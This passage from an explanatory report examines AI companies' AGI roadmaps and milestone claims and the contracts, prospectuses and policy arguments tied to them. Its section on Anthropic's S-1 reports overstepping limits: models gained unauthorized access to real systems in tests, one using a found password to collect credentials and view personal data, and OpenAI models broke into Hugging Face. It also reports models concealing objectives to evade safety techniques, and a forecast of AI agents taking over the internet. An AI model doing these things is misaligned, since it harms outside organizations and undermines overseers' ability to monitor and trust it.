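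That argument justifies only some of the changes. It works when a system passes a test but turns out to lack the ability the test was meant to reveal. Goertzel's view of Astra partly fits this case. He found that it was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and he thought it still lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected instead that today's models need to read most of the internet and use huge amounts of computing power. He argued that a truly intelligent system would be more compact and learn better from less data. That may be a worthwhile research goal, but a system that can do a job well is no less able to do it because its training took so much data and computing power.

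OpenAI has itself used much the same reasoning as the skeptics. During the October 2025 livestream, Pachocki recalled that achievements such as winning at chess and Go, handling natural language and solving math problems had once seemed like "the obvious milestones towards AGI." Machines had since passed these tests, and he concluded that none of them had amounted to AGI. OpenAI now treated them as rough signs of how many years away AGI was.

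## What payments and rights have depended on a milestone?

From 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft stood to lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI built AGI, so whoever decided that AGI had arrived would also help decide who could sell it. The companies changed the terms several times and finally agreed on payments that do not depend on technical progress.

### The AGI clause in OpenAI's deal with Microsoft

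The clause began as a limit on what OpenAI would license. When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI wrote that it needed a lot of capital for computing power. It intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies," with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Willison, who traced the wording through OpenAI's website, pointed out that a contract like this needs a more concrete definition of AGI than the one in OpenAI's charter. Under the charter's definition, machines must outperform humans at most valuable work, and two honest people could easily disagree by ten years about when that had begun.

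OpenAI's announcement did not say who would decide whether AGI had been reached, but the company's later wording implies that OpenAI would. Microsoft could presumably have disputed that the system met the definition. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, which would put its most valuable technology outside Microsoft's license, so Microsoft stood to gain from a delay. But OpenAI had a good reason not to rush, because it relied on Microsoft for money and computing power.

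In 2023 the companies reportedly replaced the vague definition with a financial one. According to a December 2024 report in The Information, which Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The figure came from documents OpenAI had given to investors, who could therefore know what "AGI" meant in the contract while the public had only the charter.

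This definition protected Microsoft, which would keep its rights until OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay the early investors everything they were entitled to. But profit is a poor measure of intelligence. An AI that did most jobs better than people might never earn $100 billion if competitors sold something similar at cost, and a much weaker system could earn that much by selling advertisements very well.

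OpenAI still gained from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, but they would now have had to argue about profits. The test required only the ability to generate the profits, so OpenAI could in principle have declared AGI based on a forecast, before earning them, and Microsoft could have responded with a lower forecast.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Until AGI, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its Azure cloud would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's API, which developers use to build on its models. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods behind its models, would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

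OpenAI could no longer end these rights just by declaring AGI. However, the panel could rule only on a declaration by OpenAI, so OpenAI could delay verification indefinitely by not making one. The 2030 limit also reduced what Microsoft could gain from a delay. If the panel had verified AGI in January 2028, Microsoft would have lost its research rights three years early, but by 2031 those rights would already have expired.

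On February 27, 2026, the companies stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. Readers who didn't already know the definition learned little from this statement. If the $100 billion test still applied, the panel would have needed accounting expertise at least as much as AI expertise.

Two months later, on April 27, the companies announced terms under which the definition no longer mattered. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," at the same percentage as before but with a cap on the total. Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

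OpenAI gave up the chance that AGI would end its payments early, but gained a cap on those payments and the freedom to license its technology more widely. Microsoft lost its exclusivity but no longer risked being cut off by a declaration of AGI. Under this contract, neither company now gains from an early or late declaration.

Suppose OpenAI had formally declared AGI on September 3, 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra. The consequences would have depended on which terms applied.

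| Terms | Effect of the declaration | Microsoft's possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Astra falls outside Microsoft's license | Astra does not meet the charter's definition |
| 2023, as reported | None, unless OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit | The profit forecast is too optimistic |
| October 2025 | The panel reviews the claim, and Microsoft loses its exclusive rights if the panel agrees | The panel should reject the claim |
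| April 2026 | None | None needed |

The terms in the last row applied when Greg Brockman welcomed the "AGI era" at Astra's launch. Under those terms, even a formal declaration of AGI would not have freed OpenAI from its obligations to Microsoft, so Brockman was not trying to do that.

OpenAI was freer to use the term "AGI" after the clause ended, but that is weak evidence about why Brockman used it. Astra was also a new and very capable model, and he might have said the same thing at its launch under the old terms. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI's leaders had privately agreed before April that they had AGI and kept quiet because of Microsoft, but nothing in the public terms shows that they did.

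The timing also isn't evidence for or against other commercial motives. OpenAI had a product to sell, was preparing to go public, and had signed another large deal that contained a secret milestone.

### Amazon's $35 billion and the redacted milestone

On the day of the February joint statement, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. The investment was part of a $110 billion funding round, to which SoftBank and Nvidia each contributed $30 billion. Amazon would pay $15 billion by March 31 and about $35 billion later.

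GeekWire examined the terms in Amazon's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator for financial markets. Amazon may buy the remaining shares whenever it wants, but two events can force it to. One is an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. The other is a "Mandatory Funding Event," after which Amazon has five business days to buy them all. Amazon redacted the definition of that event.

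Amazon's commitment expires at the end of 2028, or sooner if the companies terminate a separate collaboration agreement, which they have not published. Amazon also redacted some of the conditions for the later purchase and other events that could cancel it.

The suggestion that the hidden milestone is AGI comes from journalists. Before the companies had agreed on terms, The Information reported that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI reaching AGI or going public, citing three people involved who had communicated with OpenAI executives. The report was right about going public, which makes its claim about AGI more believable. But negotiators often drop or rewrite terms, so the final agreement may not include the AGI condition. The Verge and others later speculated that the redacted condition was AGI.

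Sam Altman seemed to deny this. "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," he told CNBC on the day of the announcement. GeekWire took the remark as a signal that Amazon's deal had no AGI clause. Read literally, though, the remark only rules out clauses like Microsoft's, under which an investor's rights would stop at AGI. OpenAI could have agreed to the kind of term that The Information described, under which an investor would start paying at AGI, without contradicting Altman.

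The hidden event could just as well be a revenue target or the opening of a data center. Companies routinely redact commercial terms, so the secrecy is not suspicious in itself. But because of it, outsiders cannot tell whether an OpenAI milestone announcement also helps bring in $35 billion.

The forced purchase matters most when Amazon would rather wait. If OpenAI's value rises well above the $730 billion at which it raised the money, Amazon will probably want to buy the shares anyway, assuming it can still pay the February price. If investors lose enthusiasm, the Mandatory Funding Event becomes much more valuable to OpenAI. OpenAI would then also be tempted to declare a milestone, unless the contract defines the milestone strictly or leaves the decision to someone else.

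Each company can ask a court to order the other to carry out the agreement, and both gave up their right to a jury trial. A judge might therefore have to decide whether OpenAI had reached a milestone that the public has never seen.

Amazon has reasons to support OpenAI that don't depend on any milestone. OpenAI agreed to expand its contract with Amazon's cloud business by $100 billion over eight years, twice Amazon's maximum investment. It also committed to use two gigawatts of computing capacity based on Amazon's own AI chips.

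The IPO trigger is much easier to check than AGI, because a company must register its shares with the SEC, usually on Form S-1, before selling them to the public in the United States. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted a draft confidentially in June 2026 but had not decided when to go public. That submission alone did not make Amazon's money due, because Amazon has until four weeks after OpenAI notifies it of a confidential filing or five business days after the public S-1, whichever is later.

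### AGI and stages in Chinese prospectuses

Before an IPO, a company publishes a prospectus, which describes its business, its finances and the risks of buying its shares. Investors may be able to sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so companies tend to word it more carefully than a speech or a blog post.

Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers of AI models, applied to list in Hong Kong under special rules for technology companies because they could not meet the exchange's usual financial tests. Zhipu told prospective investors that it had set out in 2019 to pursue AGI, but it sorted its main products by three human faculties (deep thinking, cognition and tool use). These categories were more modest than the five levels in Zhang Fan's 2024 talk, which ended with AI surpassing humans. Zhipu could show investors products for each of the three faculties, which would have been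 much harder to do for Zhang's last two levels.

MiniMax told investors that its goal was AI that performs "the full range of human intellectual tasks," including learning, reasoning and planning, which is very close to a definition of AGI. It also said it had been "consistently iterating our models to higher intelligence levels," but its summary did not number or define any levels, so an investor could not tell whether the next model had reached one.

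MiniMax had made operating losses since its founding and warned that these might continue. According to its accounts, it earned $53.4 million in revenue in the first nine months of 2025, about two-thirds of it from a video generator and an app for chatting with virtual characters. Its general-purpose agent, which could research, write code and prepare presentations, brought in 1.4% of revenue. The agent was the product closest to the company's stated goal, but investors were buying shares in a business that earned most of its revenue from entertainment.

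### Anthropic's threshold changes during its IPO

Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, 2026, and in the next 15 days twice revised its statement about the threshold in its safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI." On November 2, it added that it "may imminently meet" this threshold (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). On November 10, it told investors that it had met the threshold, as Zinner reported.

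On November 5, between the two revisions, METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The timing suggests that METR's work may have influenced the determination, but Anthropic did not give it as the reason.

Anthropic listed the November 2 warning among the risk factors in its prospectus, but investors could easily have read it as good news. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the original filing that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop," or recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If so, AI that speeds up Anthropic's research is a sign that the plan is working as well as a hazard.

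As far as is publicly known, no payment depended on the threshold, but a lot of money was at stake. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on November 18, eight days after telling investors that it had met the threshold. At that price, the new shares it sold would raise about $79 billion before costs. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, still gave an expected price of $70 to $78. The increase is weak evidence about the threshold, since investors had much other information about the company.

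The SEC allowed the sale to go ahead without checking the claim. A standard notice on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor judged whether the prospectus is accurate. A milestone claim in a prospectus may carry more legal risk for the company than one in a blog post, but the company can still be the one judging whether it reached the milestone.

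### Risk factors compared with public statements

Anthropic's executives had often been more alarming in public than its prospectus, though one might expect lawyers to make a prospectus the gloomier of the two. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) and *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) compared the filing with warnings from the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A third comparison comes from a blog post by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which Fortune (2026) covered in June.

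| Subject | Public statement | Wording in the S-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| AI acting on its own | In September, Amodei said that AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents in taking over the internet within a year, perhaps in as little as six months | AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" |
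| AI building AI | Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and the company is heading toward recursive self-improvement | Models write "a large and growing share of our code," and misaligned behavior could undermine safety research |

The warnings in the right-hand column are harder to disprove than the public statements because they use "could" rather than probabilities, dates and percentages. For example, Amodei's forecast will be wrong if AI is not capable of taking over the internet by September 2027, but the warning in the S-1 will still be true.

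The third row also shows one fact serving two purposes. In June, Favaro and Clark used Claude's coding to show how quickly AI was advancing. In October, Anthropic told investors that its growing reliance on Claude could cause it to lose track of what was happening in its own operations.

Favaro and Clark published their post three days after Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. They made Anthropic's technology sound extremely powerful, which could attract investors, but they also urged an industrywide pause in AI development. A pause would probably hurt a company spending heavily on new models, so fundraising alone does not explain the post well.

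Readers disagreed about how candid the S-1 was. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called it "an unusually candid warning." Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down the danger quite a lot, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most problems with its models' behavior as ordinary ones. Both can be right, because the warnings were extreme for a prospectus but mild by Anthropic's standards.

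The length of the risk factors doesn't settle the matter, because a company can easily add general warnings, and a list that covers almost everything offers some protection whatever happens. Ortutay reported that the risk factors took up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. Axios counted 69,800 words, more than four times as many as in Meta's.

Specific disclosures are better evidence of candor. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, according to Mills, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic also said it found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

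The company also warned that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result." Such a decline would matter for every risk threshold in its policy, because a threshold can trigger safeguards only if the company can tell when a model has crossed it.

Outsiders could not make the same comparison for OpenAI in June, because its draft S-1 was confidential, including the risk factors and any definition of AGI. Altman did give the public a new set of stages. In a long post published alongside the IPO announcement, he described OpenAI as entering a "third phase" and argued that AI should be broadly distributed, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026).

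## Do the roadmaps inform the public, or serve investors, recruits and policymakers?

OpenAI argues that publishing its progress supports democratic governance. When it announced its research intern, it wrote that AGI can benefit all of humanity only under such governance, which requires informed public debate. In its view, people need reports on risks and accidents, but they also need to know how the most capable systems are developing inside AI companies and how those systems are speeding up research there. OpenAI wants a law requiring AI companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement (RSI), and it plans to keep publishing even without one.

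Some critics argue that milestones such as AGI carry little information no matter who announces them. Others think the announcements mainly bring AI companies money and power.

### The case for public value

A few companies do most of the leading AI research and publish little of it. Voters and lawmakers who don't know what these companies are building can't sensibly decide how to regulate it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had just vetoed, but agreed that a misinformed public might pass harmful laws or fail to act when it should.

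Ball and Kokotajlo proposed telling the public whenever a company first observes a major new capability, as measured by its own safety plan. The company would disclose that it had the capability but not how it achieved it. A government institute could publish the disclosure without naming the company. An anonymous notice would still tell people what AI can do, but it would not help the company sell shares or hire staff. OpenAI's milestone claims, by contrast, always identify the company and often leave the capability vague.

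Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* also argued for prompt disclosure, so that people have more time to prepare. It cited an analyst who could not tell from OpenAI's published tests whether o1-preview met the company's definition of "high risk," and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Sam Altman had used the o1 models as evidence that OpenAI had reached Level 2. So the public got a confident statement about o1's capabilities and test results that left its danger unclear.

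Shared stages could also give lawmakers a common vocabulary. Kokotajlo now works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by forcing more transparency from AI companies, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as moderating when companies develop AI above a specified capability level. A rule like that needs levels that mean the same thing at every company. The companies' own roadmaps don't provide them, since OpenAI and Zhipu define Level 4 differently.

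Another advantage of dated goals is that people can compare them with what happens. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) recommends that companies predict a model's capabilities before training it, and state who will test it and with what support. Outsiders could then check whether the company did what it had promised. But a specific promise only helps if somebody can see the result. OpenAI once promised 20% of its computing power to a safety team, but the public had no way to see how much the team received. It received just 1–2%, according to Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial*.

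A level roadmap also predicts the order in which capabilities will arrive. AI didn't have to solve problems like someone with a doctorate before it could act as an agent. Many people run grocery stores without a doctorate, and few of them invent anything, so "Organizations" could in principle have come before "Reasoners" or "Innovators." OpenAI's order has held up fairly well so far, at least on its short definitions. The o1 models came before Operator, and Operator came before Astra's work on prime numbers. Someone who took the five levels seriously in 2024 would have had a roughly correct idea of what was coming next, but wouldn't have known when to expect it.

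### What outsiders have done with the companies' data

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* first calls on companies to publish information about how far they have automated their research, in the hope that outside experts will use it to build models and make projections. In November 2026, two analyses did this and reached very different conclusions.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures from OpenAI and Google to criticize forecasts of imminent superintelligence. One extrapolation from benchmarks implied that by September the best models could complete tasks that take humans 26.7 hours, with 80% success. For real research tasks completed by agents at the same success rate, the estimate from OpenAI's internal data was about 12 minutes and Google's was about 9. The benchmark figure was therefore 133 times as long as OpenAI's and 177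 times as long as Google's. When Naam used the same models on both sides of the comparison, the gaps fell to 33 and 41 times.

These numbers may make the agents look worse than they are. Naam discusses one objection, that some tasks in the real-world data may be impossible, whereas a benchmark normally contains only tasks that somebody has solved.

Eleven days earlier, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had moved in the other direction in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The group, which includes Kokotajlo, calculated from METR's findings about Anthropic that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. All the forecasters now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI will reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather have AI researchers alone than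 the best human researchers without AI.

The two analyses disagree less about the present than they seem to. Naam looked at how reliably agents finish tasks, while Lifland and colleagues looked at how fast models improve. An agent that often fails at long tasks can still speed up research if a person notices its mistakes early. The main disagreement is about what happens next, and the published data hasn't settled it.

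Still, the data changed what well-informed people thought, which is reasonable evidence that it was informative. The milestone claims apparently changed their views much less. The methods in Lifland and colleagues' summary use measured rates of progress, Anthropic's graph of how much of its research is automated, and companies' own estimates of how much AI helps their staff. None starts from a company's announcement that it has reached a stage. Lifland and colleagues warn that the companies' estimates may be too optimistic.

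OpenAI also hoped its report would encourage other companies to disclose more, and there is some early evidence that it has. Naam thought that OpenAI had "set the bar for transparency" and that Google appeared to be following, but criticized Anthropic for lagging behind.

### Does it matter when AGI arrives?

A milestone is useful to other people if they can tell when someone has reached it and if reaching it changes what they should do. Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, argue that AGI meets neither condition. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, the goal of the Manhattan Project. Nobody could doubt that a bomb had exploded, and its use quickly changed world politics.

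They expect no such shock from AGI mainly because technologies spread slowly. Businesses have to design products, train workers and reorganize themselves before a new technology makes them much more productive, and laws have to adapt as well. This took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged below 3%, and the period was remarkable for how long the growth lasted.

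Kapoor and Narayanan also think that no laboratory test could show whether a system meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. For example, whether AI can outperform medical researchers depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, which they shouldn't. The answer therefore depends as much on society as on the AI. Companies can use benchmarks instead, but this encourages them to build systems that do well on benchmarks and may be much less useful elsewhere.

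OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) offers a good example for this side of the argument. It says that people had talked about the Turing test for decades, and that after AI passed the popular version, "not much about the world changed."

Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that a company's declaration of AGI would have no implications for how businesses should plan or how policymakers should react. Greg Brockman's "AGI era" remark 16 months later was a fair test of that prediction. Six days after the remark, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer urged Congress to pass AI safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). His urgent case rested on Astra's capabilities, the evidence of faster research and an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He made it without using the term "AGI", so lawmakers probably didn't need to know whether AGI had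 arrived.

The argument that AI spreads slowly through the economy is weaker when applied to AI companies themselves. OpenAI's researchers made coding agents part of their daily work in less than eight months, which didn't depend on hospitals or banks reorganizing. The argument is also weaker for attacks, because a model that can break into well-protected computers is dangerous as soon as one criminal has it, however slowly the rest of the economy adapts.

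Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that capability is different from power. A model may be able to do something dangerous, but people decide which tools and permissions it gets, and businesses have strong reasons to supervise it. Much of the disagreement is about how reliably they will do that. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is evidence that companies sometimes give AI more power than they intended.

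A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, objected that Narayanan seems to foresee AI that chief executives could consult on most of their big decisions. That seems to be AGI, or very close to it. But this is mainly an objection to calling such technology "normal," and executives might still take years to trust it.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement (RSI), which might have sudden effects even if the wider economy changes slowly. They therefore agree with OpenAI that someone should track RSI, and they think early warning systems for it are important. But they point out that a company could have AGI while being far from RSI, or the reverse, so their argument counts against announcements of AGI much more than against reports on automated research.

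### AGI as a goal for everyone

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, are more worried about a whole field organizing itself around a vague term. People who say "AGI" appear to share a goal, but they often disagree about what it is and why it would be good. AI developers can take advantage of this because they make the detailed decisions about what to build. Outsiders may then believe that a system has achieved one goal when it has achieved another.

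Vague goals also lead to bad science. Researchers normally distinguish exploring data for ideas from testing a hypothesis they wrote down beforehand. A term like "AGI" makes it easy to explore first and then present whatever turned up as the planned result. OpenAI's intern claim had a milder version of this problem, because the company published many measurements but had never set a pass mark.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend setting several, much more specific goals and giving people outside AI research a larger role in choosing them. OpenAI's dated goals are more specific than its five levels were, but they fall short on the other recommendations because OpenAI internally chose a single path, toward automated research. A company is entitled to pick its own strategy, so this criticism applies mainly when the company also asks for public money or special rules on the grounds that everyone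 shares its goal.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that defining AGI more carefully, as Morris and colleagues tried to do with their levels, would control how people use such a famous word. They admit that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the problems. But "intelligence" and "generality" sound beneficial in almost any setting, so interested parties can attach their own hopes or fears to AGI and use them to demand more power and resources.

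The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, also argued in 2025 that AGI serves as an argument for the industry's power. If AGI is close and will solve most other problems, complaints about electricity use or market dominance can look petty, and helping the few companies that might build it looks like a public duty. The best reply is that a prediction can be convenient for a company and still be correct, in which case governments would have even more need to know about it.

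Sociologists of expectations, who study how beliefs about future technology affect the present, argue that even an honest promise can help bring about what it predicts. Suppose Larkfield, the invented accounting company, promises an AI accountant by next December. Investors provide money because of the promise, engineers join because of the money, and the company then needs to show progress to keep both. If Larkfield succeeds, it will be partly because of the promise, so its success is weak evidence that the company had good reason for the prediction at the time.

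The same applies to OpenAI's goals for 2026 and 2028. Altman presented them along with plans for enormous spending on computing power, which would make the goals easier to reach. The dates can still inform the public, because what OpenAI has in 2028 will depend on its budget and determination as well as the state of the science.

### Recruits and staff

Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that a company seen as a leader in AI gets better access to talent, which gives it a reason to declare AGI. This is plausible, but the evidence that roadmaps attract recruits is thin. In July 2026 The Information reported that a line of young PhDs constantly surrounded OpenAI's booth at a machine learning conference in Seoul, waiting to talk to its researchers and recruiters or to play a claw machine.

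The line shows that many researchers were interested in OpenAI, but not that its roadmap was the reason. High pay, plentiful computing power and the fame of ChatGPT would probably have drawn a crowd anyway. To measure a roadmap's effect on recruiting, a company could compare applications before and after a milestone claim, or ask new employees what persuaded them to join.

OpenAI's research intern goal may even have hurt recruiting. The reporter thought OpenAI had "potentially bad news" for the people in line, because human internships there were likely to be scarce. This was useful information for a student choosing a career, whatever OpenAI wanted the goal to achieve.

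Current employees are a different audience. OpenAI's employees heard about the five levels before anyone else, and they are harder to impress with exaggeration because they can compare such claims with what they see every day. Some of them worry about where the roadmaps lead. IFP, a think tank, noted that in July 2026 over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Signing takes little effort and doesn't show that any particular date is right, but it does suggest that many insiders regard automated research as a serious prospect.

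### How companies use stages in policy arguments

OpenAI used RSI to argue for federal legislation three months before it announced the intern. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on June 2, it told policymakers that it saw "early signs" of RSI in current systems. It expected RSI to increase competition between developers and between countries, and to create problems that existing institutions couldn't handle. Altman was in Washington around then to meet policymakers, including both parties' House leaders, according to *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

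The proposals give a large role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. Most of the proposals would both burden and help OpenAI, so its motives are hard to infer from the text.

| Proposal | Likely cost to OpenAI | Likely benefit to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Public reports that cover progress toward RSI | Critics and competitors learn more about its work | Competitors must report too, and companies may redact trade secrets |
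| Yearly audits, and periodic technical assessments by outside experts | Outsiders examine its internal systems and controls | Its claims become more believable |
| CAISI tests the most capable models before release | Possible delays and unwelcome findings | CAISI cannot block a release, and OpenAI may go ahead if the tests run late |
| Federal law replaces state laws on the same risks | States can no longer fill gaps in a way that might suit it | One set of rules for the whole country |

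The public would probably learn much more from the measures in the first two rows than from OpenAI's roadmap. Under the third, OpenAI would still decide whether to release a model, but it would have to publish the findings and explain its response. The proposals for audits, penalties and whistleblower protection are hard to explain as simply an attempt to avoid regulation, though a company that expected regulation anyway might well have proposed a similar list.

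In September, Lehane used the intern result to support the same program, writing that agents could now perform some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. Lehane said this was not RSI but was "evidence of the direction of travel." OpenAI had published less evidence on multi-day tasks than on any others, so a member of Congress would have had little to check this argument against.

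Lehane's statement that this was not RSI also fits poorly with the June document, which described RSI as AI development that is "itself accelerated by AI." By that definition, faster research at OpenAI is RSI, or at least an early form of it. Lehane reserved the term for AI systems that independently build better successors. The difference matters because OpenAI wants the law to require companies to track progress toward RSI, and a company might report substantial progress under the looser June definition but none under Lehane's.

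Willison suspected that RSI was OpenAI's "new AGI," and noticed that the September research post didn't explain what the letters stood for, an odd omission from a post meant to inform the public. Still, RSI has one advantage over AGI as a subject for legislation, because it concerns the speed of research, which experts can at least try to measure. OpenAI acknowledged in June that policymakers lacked reliable ways to measure this, and it wanted CAISI to develop them urgently.

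The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the order of OpenAI's proposed obligations matters because some have unstated prerequisites. For example, CAISI can't certify experts to assess progress toward RSI until somebody has worked out how to assess it. The commentary also points out that most early reactions focused on why OpenAI wrote the document, and examines instead what would make the proposals work. That is a sensible approach, because a law can be good even if the company that suggested it had selfish reasons.

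Lehane also endorsed four California bills, including one on independent organizations that assess AI risks and another on standards for AI auditors. OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them, and Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. If so, OpenAI was applying its message about faster progress to its own policy positions as well as to lawmakers.

Much earlier, in March 2025, Anthropic had told the White House that it expected powerful AI by 2026 or 2027. Dario Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI, and as Kapoor and Narayanan note, his description of it includes proving unsolved theorems, writing difficult software from scratch and writing "extremely good novels." By late 2026 mathematicians could check the theorems, but there was still no agreement on who would judge the novels. Even so, the forecast gave the government a testable idea of what was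 coming, which made it a more useful warning than saying that AI might become very capable someday. It would have been useful even if Anthropic also hoped to benefit from the policies it recommended.

### Can a claim help raise money and still be informative?

A milestone claim that helps a company raise money may also inform the public. Investors want to know what a company's AI can do, for much the same reason that the public does, and they lose money if they are misled. A claim may persuade them because it contains good evidence.

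The motive matters only if it makes a false claim more likely. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an even chance that Lark-4 can do a junior accountant's monthly books. If it can, the probability that Larkfield will announce this is, say, 95%. The outsider also needs to know how likely Larkfield would be to make the same announcement if Lark-4 couldn't.

If there is a 50% chance that Larkfield would make the announcement even if it were false, because it needs money and nobody can check, the announcement should raise an outsider's confidence in the claim from 50% to only about 66%. If the chance is 10%, because an outside accounting firm marks the test, confidence should rise to about 90%. Larkfield wants investors' money just as much in both cases, but the second announcement is more informative because it would have been hard to make if it were false.

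By this standard, Brockman's "AGI era" remark was almost worthless as evidence, because OpenAI could have said the same about almost any impressive model. Siegler doubted that it was even good publicity, since people would see that nothing had changed overnight and the remark might feed a growing backlash against AI. The intern announcement was somewhat more informative. OpenAI could have stretched its definition of an intern to fit a weaker system, but publishing such detailed measurements would have been harder if its agents had been little use.

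The circumstances of the intern announcement weakly support the same conclusion. OpenAI published it over a holiday weekend (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*), a poor time to attract attention. At the same time, Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Fundraising alone doesn't explain that call well, or the pause that Anthropic's Favaro and Clark urged in June.

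How companies behave when the news is bad would be better evidence. If OpenAI reports its progress only in months when the numbers go up, readers should discount the good reports. OpenAI published its second set of measurements ten weeks after the first, with new ones such as how its agent use compares with the cost of human labor. That was a good start, but agent use was still rising. A report published after a clear slowdown would be much stronger evidence that OpenAI wants to inform people.

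Evidence of what the companies believed when they made their claims would also help. Internal messages showing that executives doubted a milestone but announced it anyway to help a funding round would be strong evidence of a promotional purpose. Messages showing that executives delayed an announcement to check the results would suggest the opposite.

Altman predicted that OpenAI would have an internal AGI by December 31, so the public will soon be able to see how the company treats a prediction that has come due. If he decides in January that OpenAI doesn't have one, the company could say so as publicly as he made the prediction and explain what is missing, or it could say nothing.

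## How have journalists reported level roadmaps and milestone claims?

OpenAI had not published its five levels when Bloomberg reported them in July 2024, so most people who know of them learned about them from the news. OpenAI published its research intern announcement in September 2026, but Greg Brockman welcomed the "AGI era" at a briefing for reporters. What the public learned therefore depended heavily on how accurately journalists reported these claims and whether they checked them.

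### How the five levels spread

Bloomberg published the story on the evening of July 11, 2024. It attributed its description of the levels, and the company's belief that it was close to Level 2, to an OpenAI spokesperson. Only the account of the GPT-4 demonstration came from an anonymous source. The story mentioned Google DeepMind's rival levels and noted that AGI did not yet exist, but it quoted no outside researcher on whether OpenAI's levels made sense.

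Other outlets repeated the story within days, and several changed it slightly. PYMNTS still cited a spokesperson but dropped the word "basic" from Level 2, which then described a system that solves problems as well as someone with a doctorate. That is a much harder standard, and being close to it sounds more impressive.

The Decoder repeated the levels but attributed the claim about Level 2 to "a source familiar with the matter," although OpenAI's own spokesperson had supplied the information. That attribution can make the claim look like a leak, which readers tend to treat as something a company wanted to hide.

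The most consequential changes concerned AGI. Axios called the list "five levels of artificial general intelligence," which would make an ordinary chatbot the first level of AGI. *ChatGPT is 4 levels away from AGI in OpenAI's scale* (Eliaçık, 2024) labeled only Level 5 "AGI." OpenAI had made neither claim. AGI could arrive before Level 5, because AI could outperform people at most jobs, and so meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, without being able to run a whole organization.

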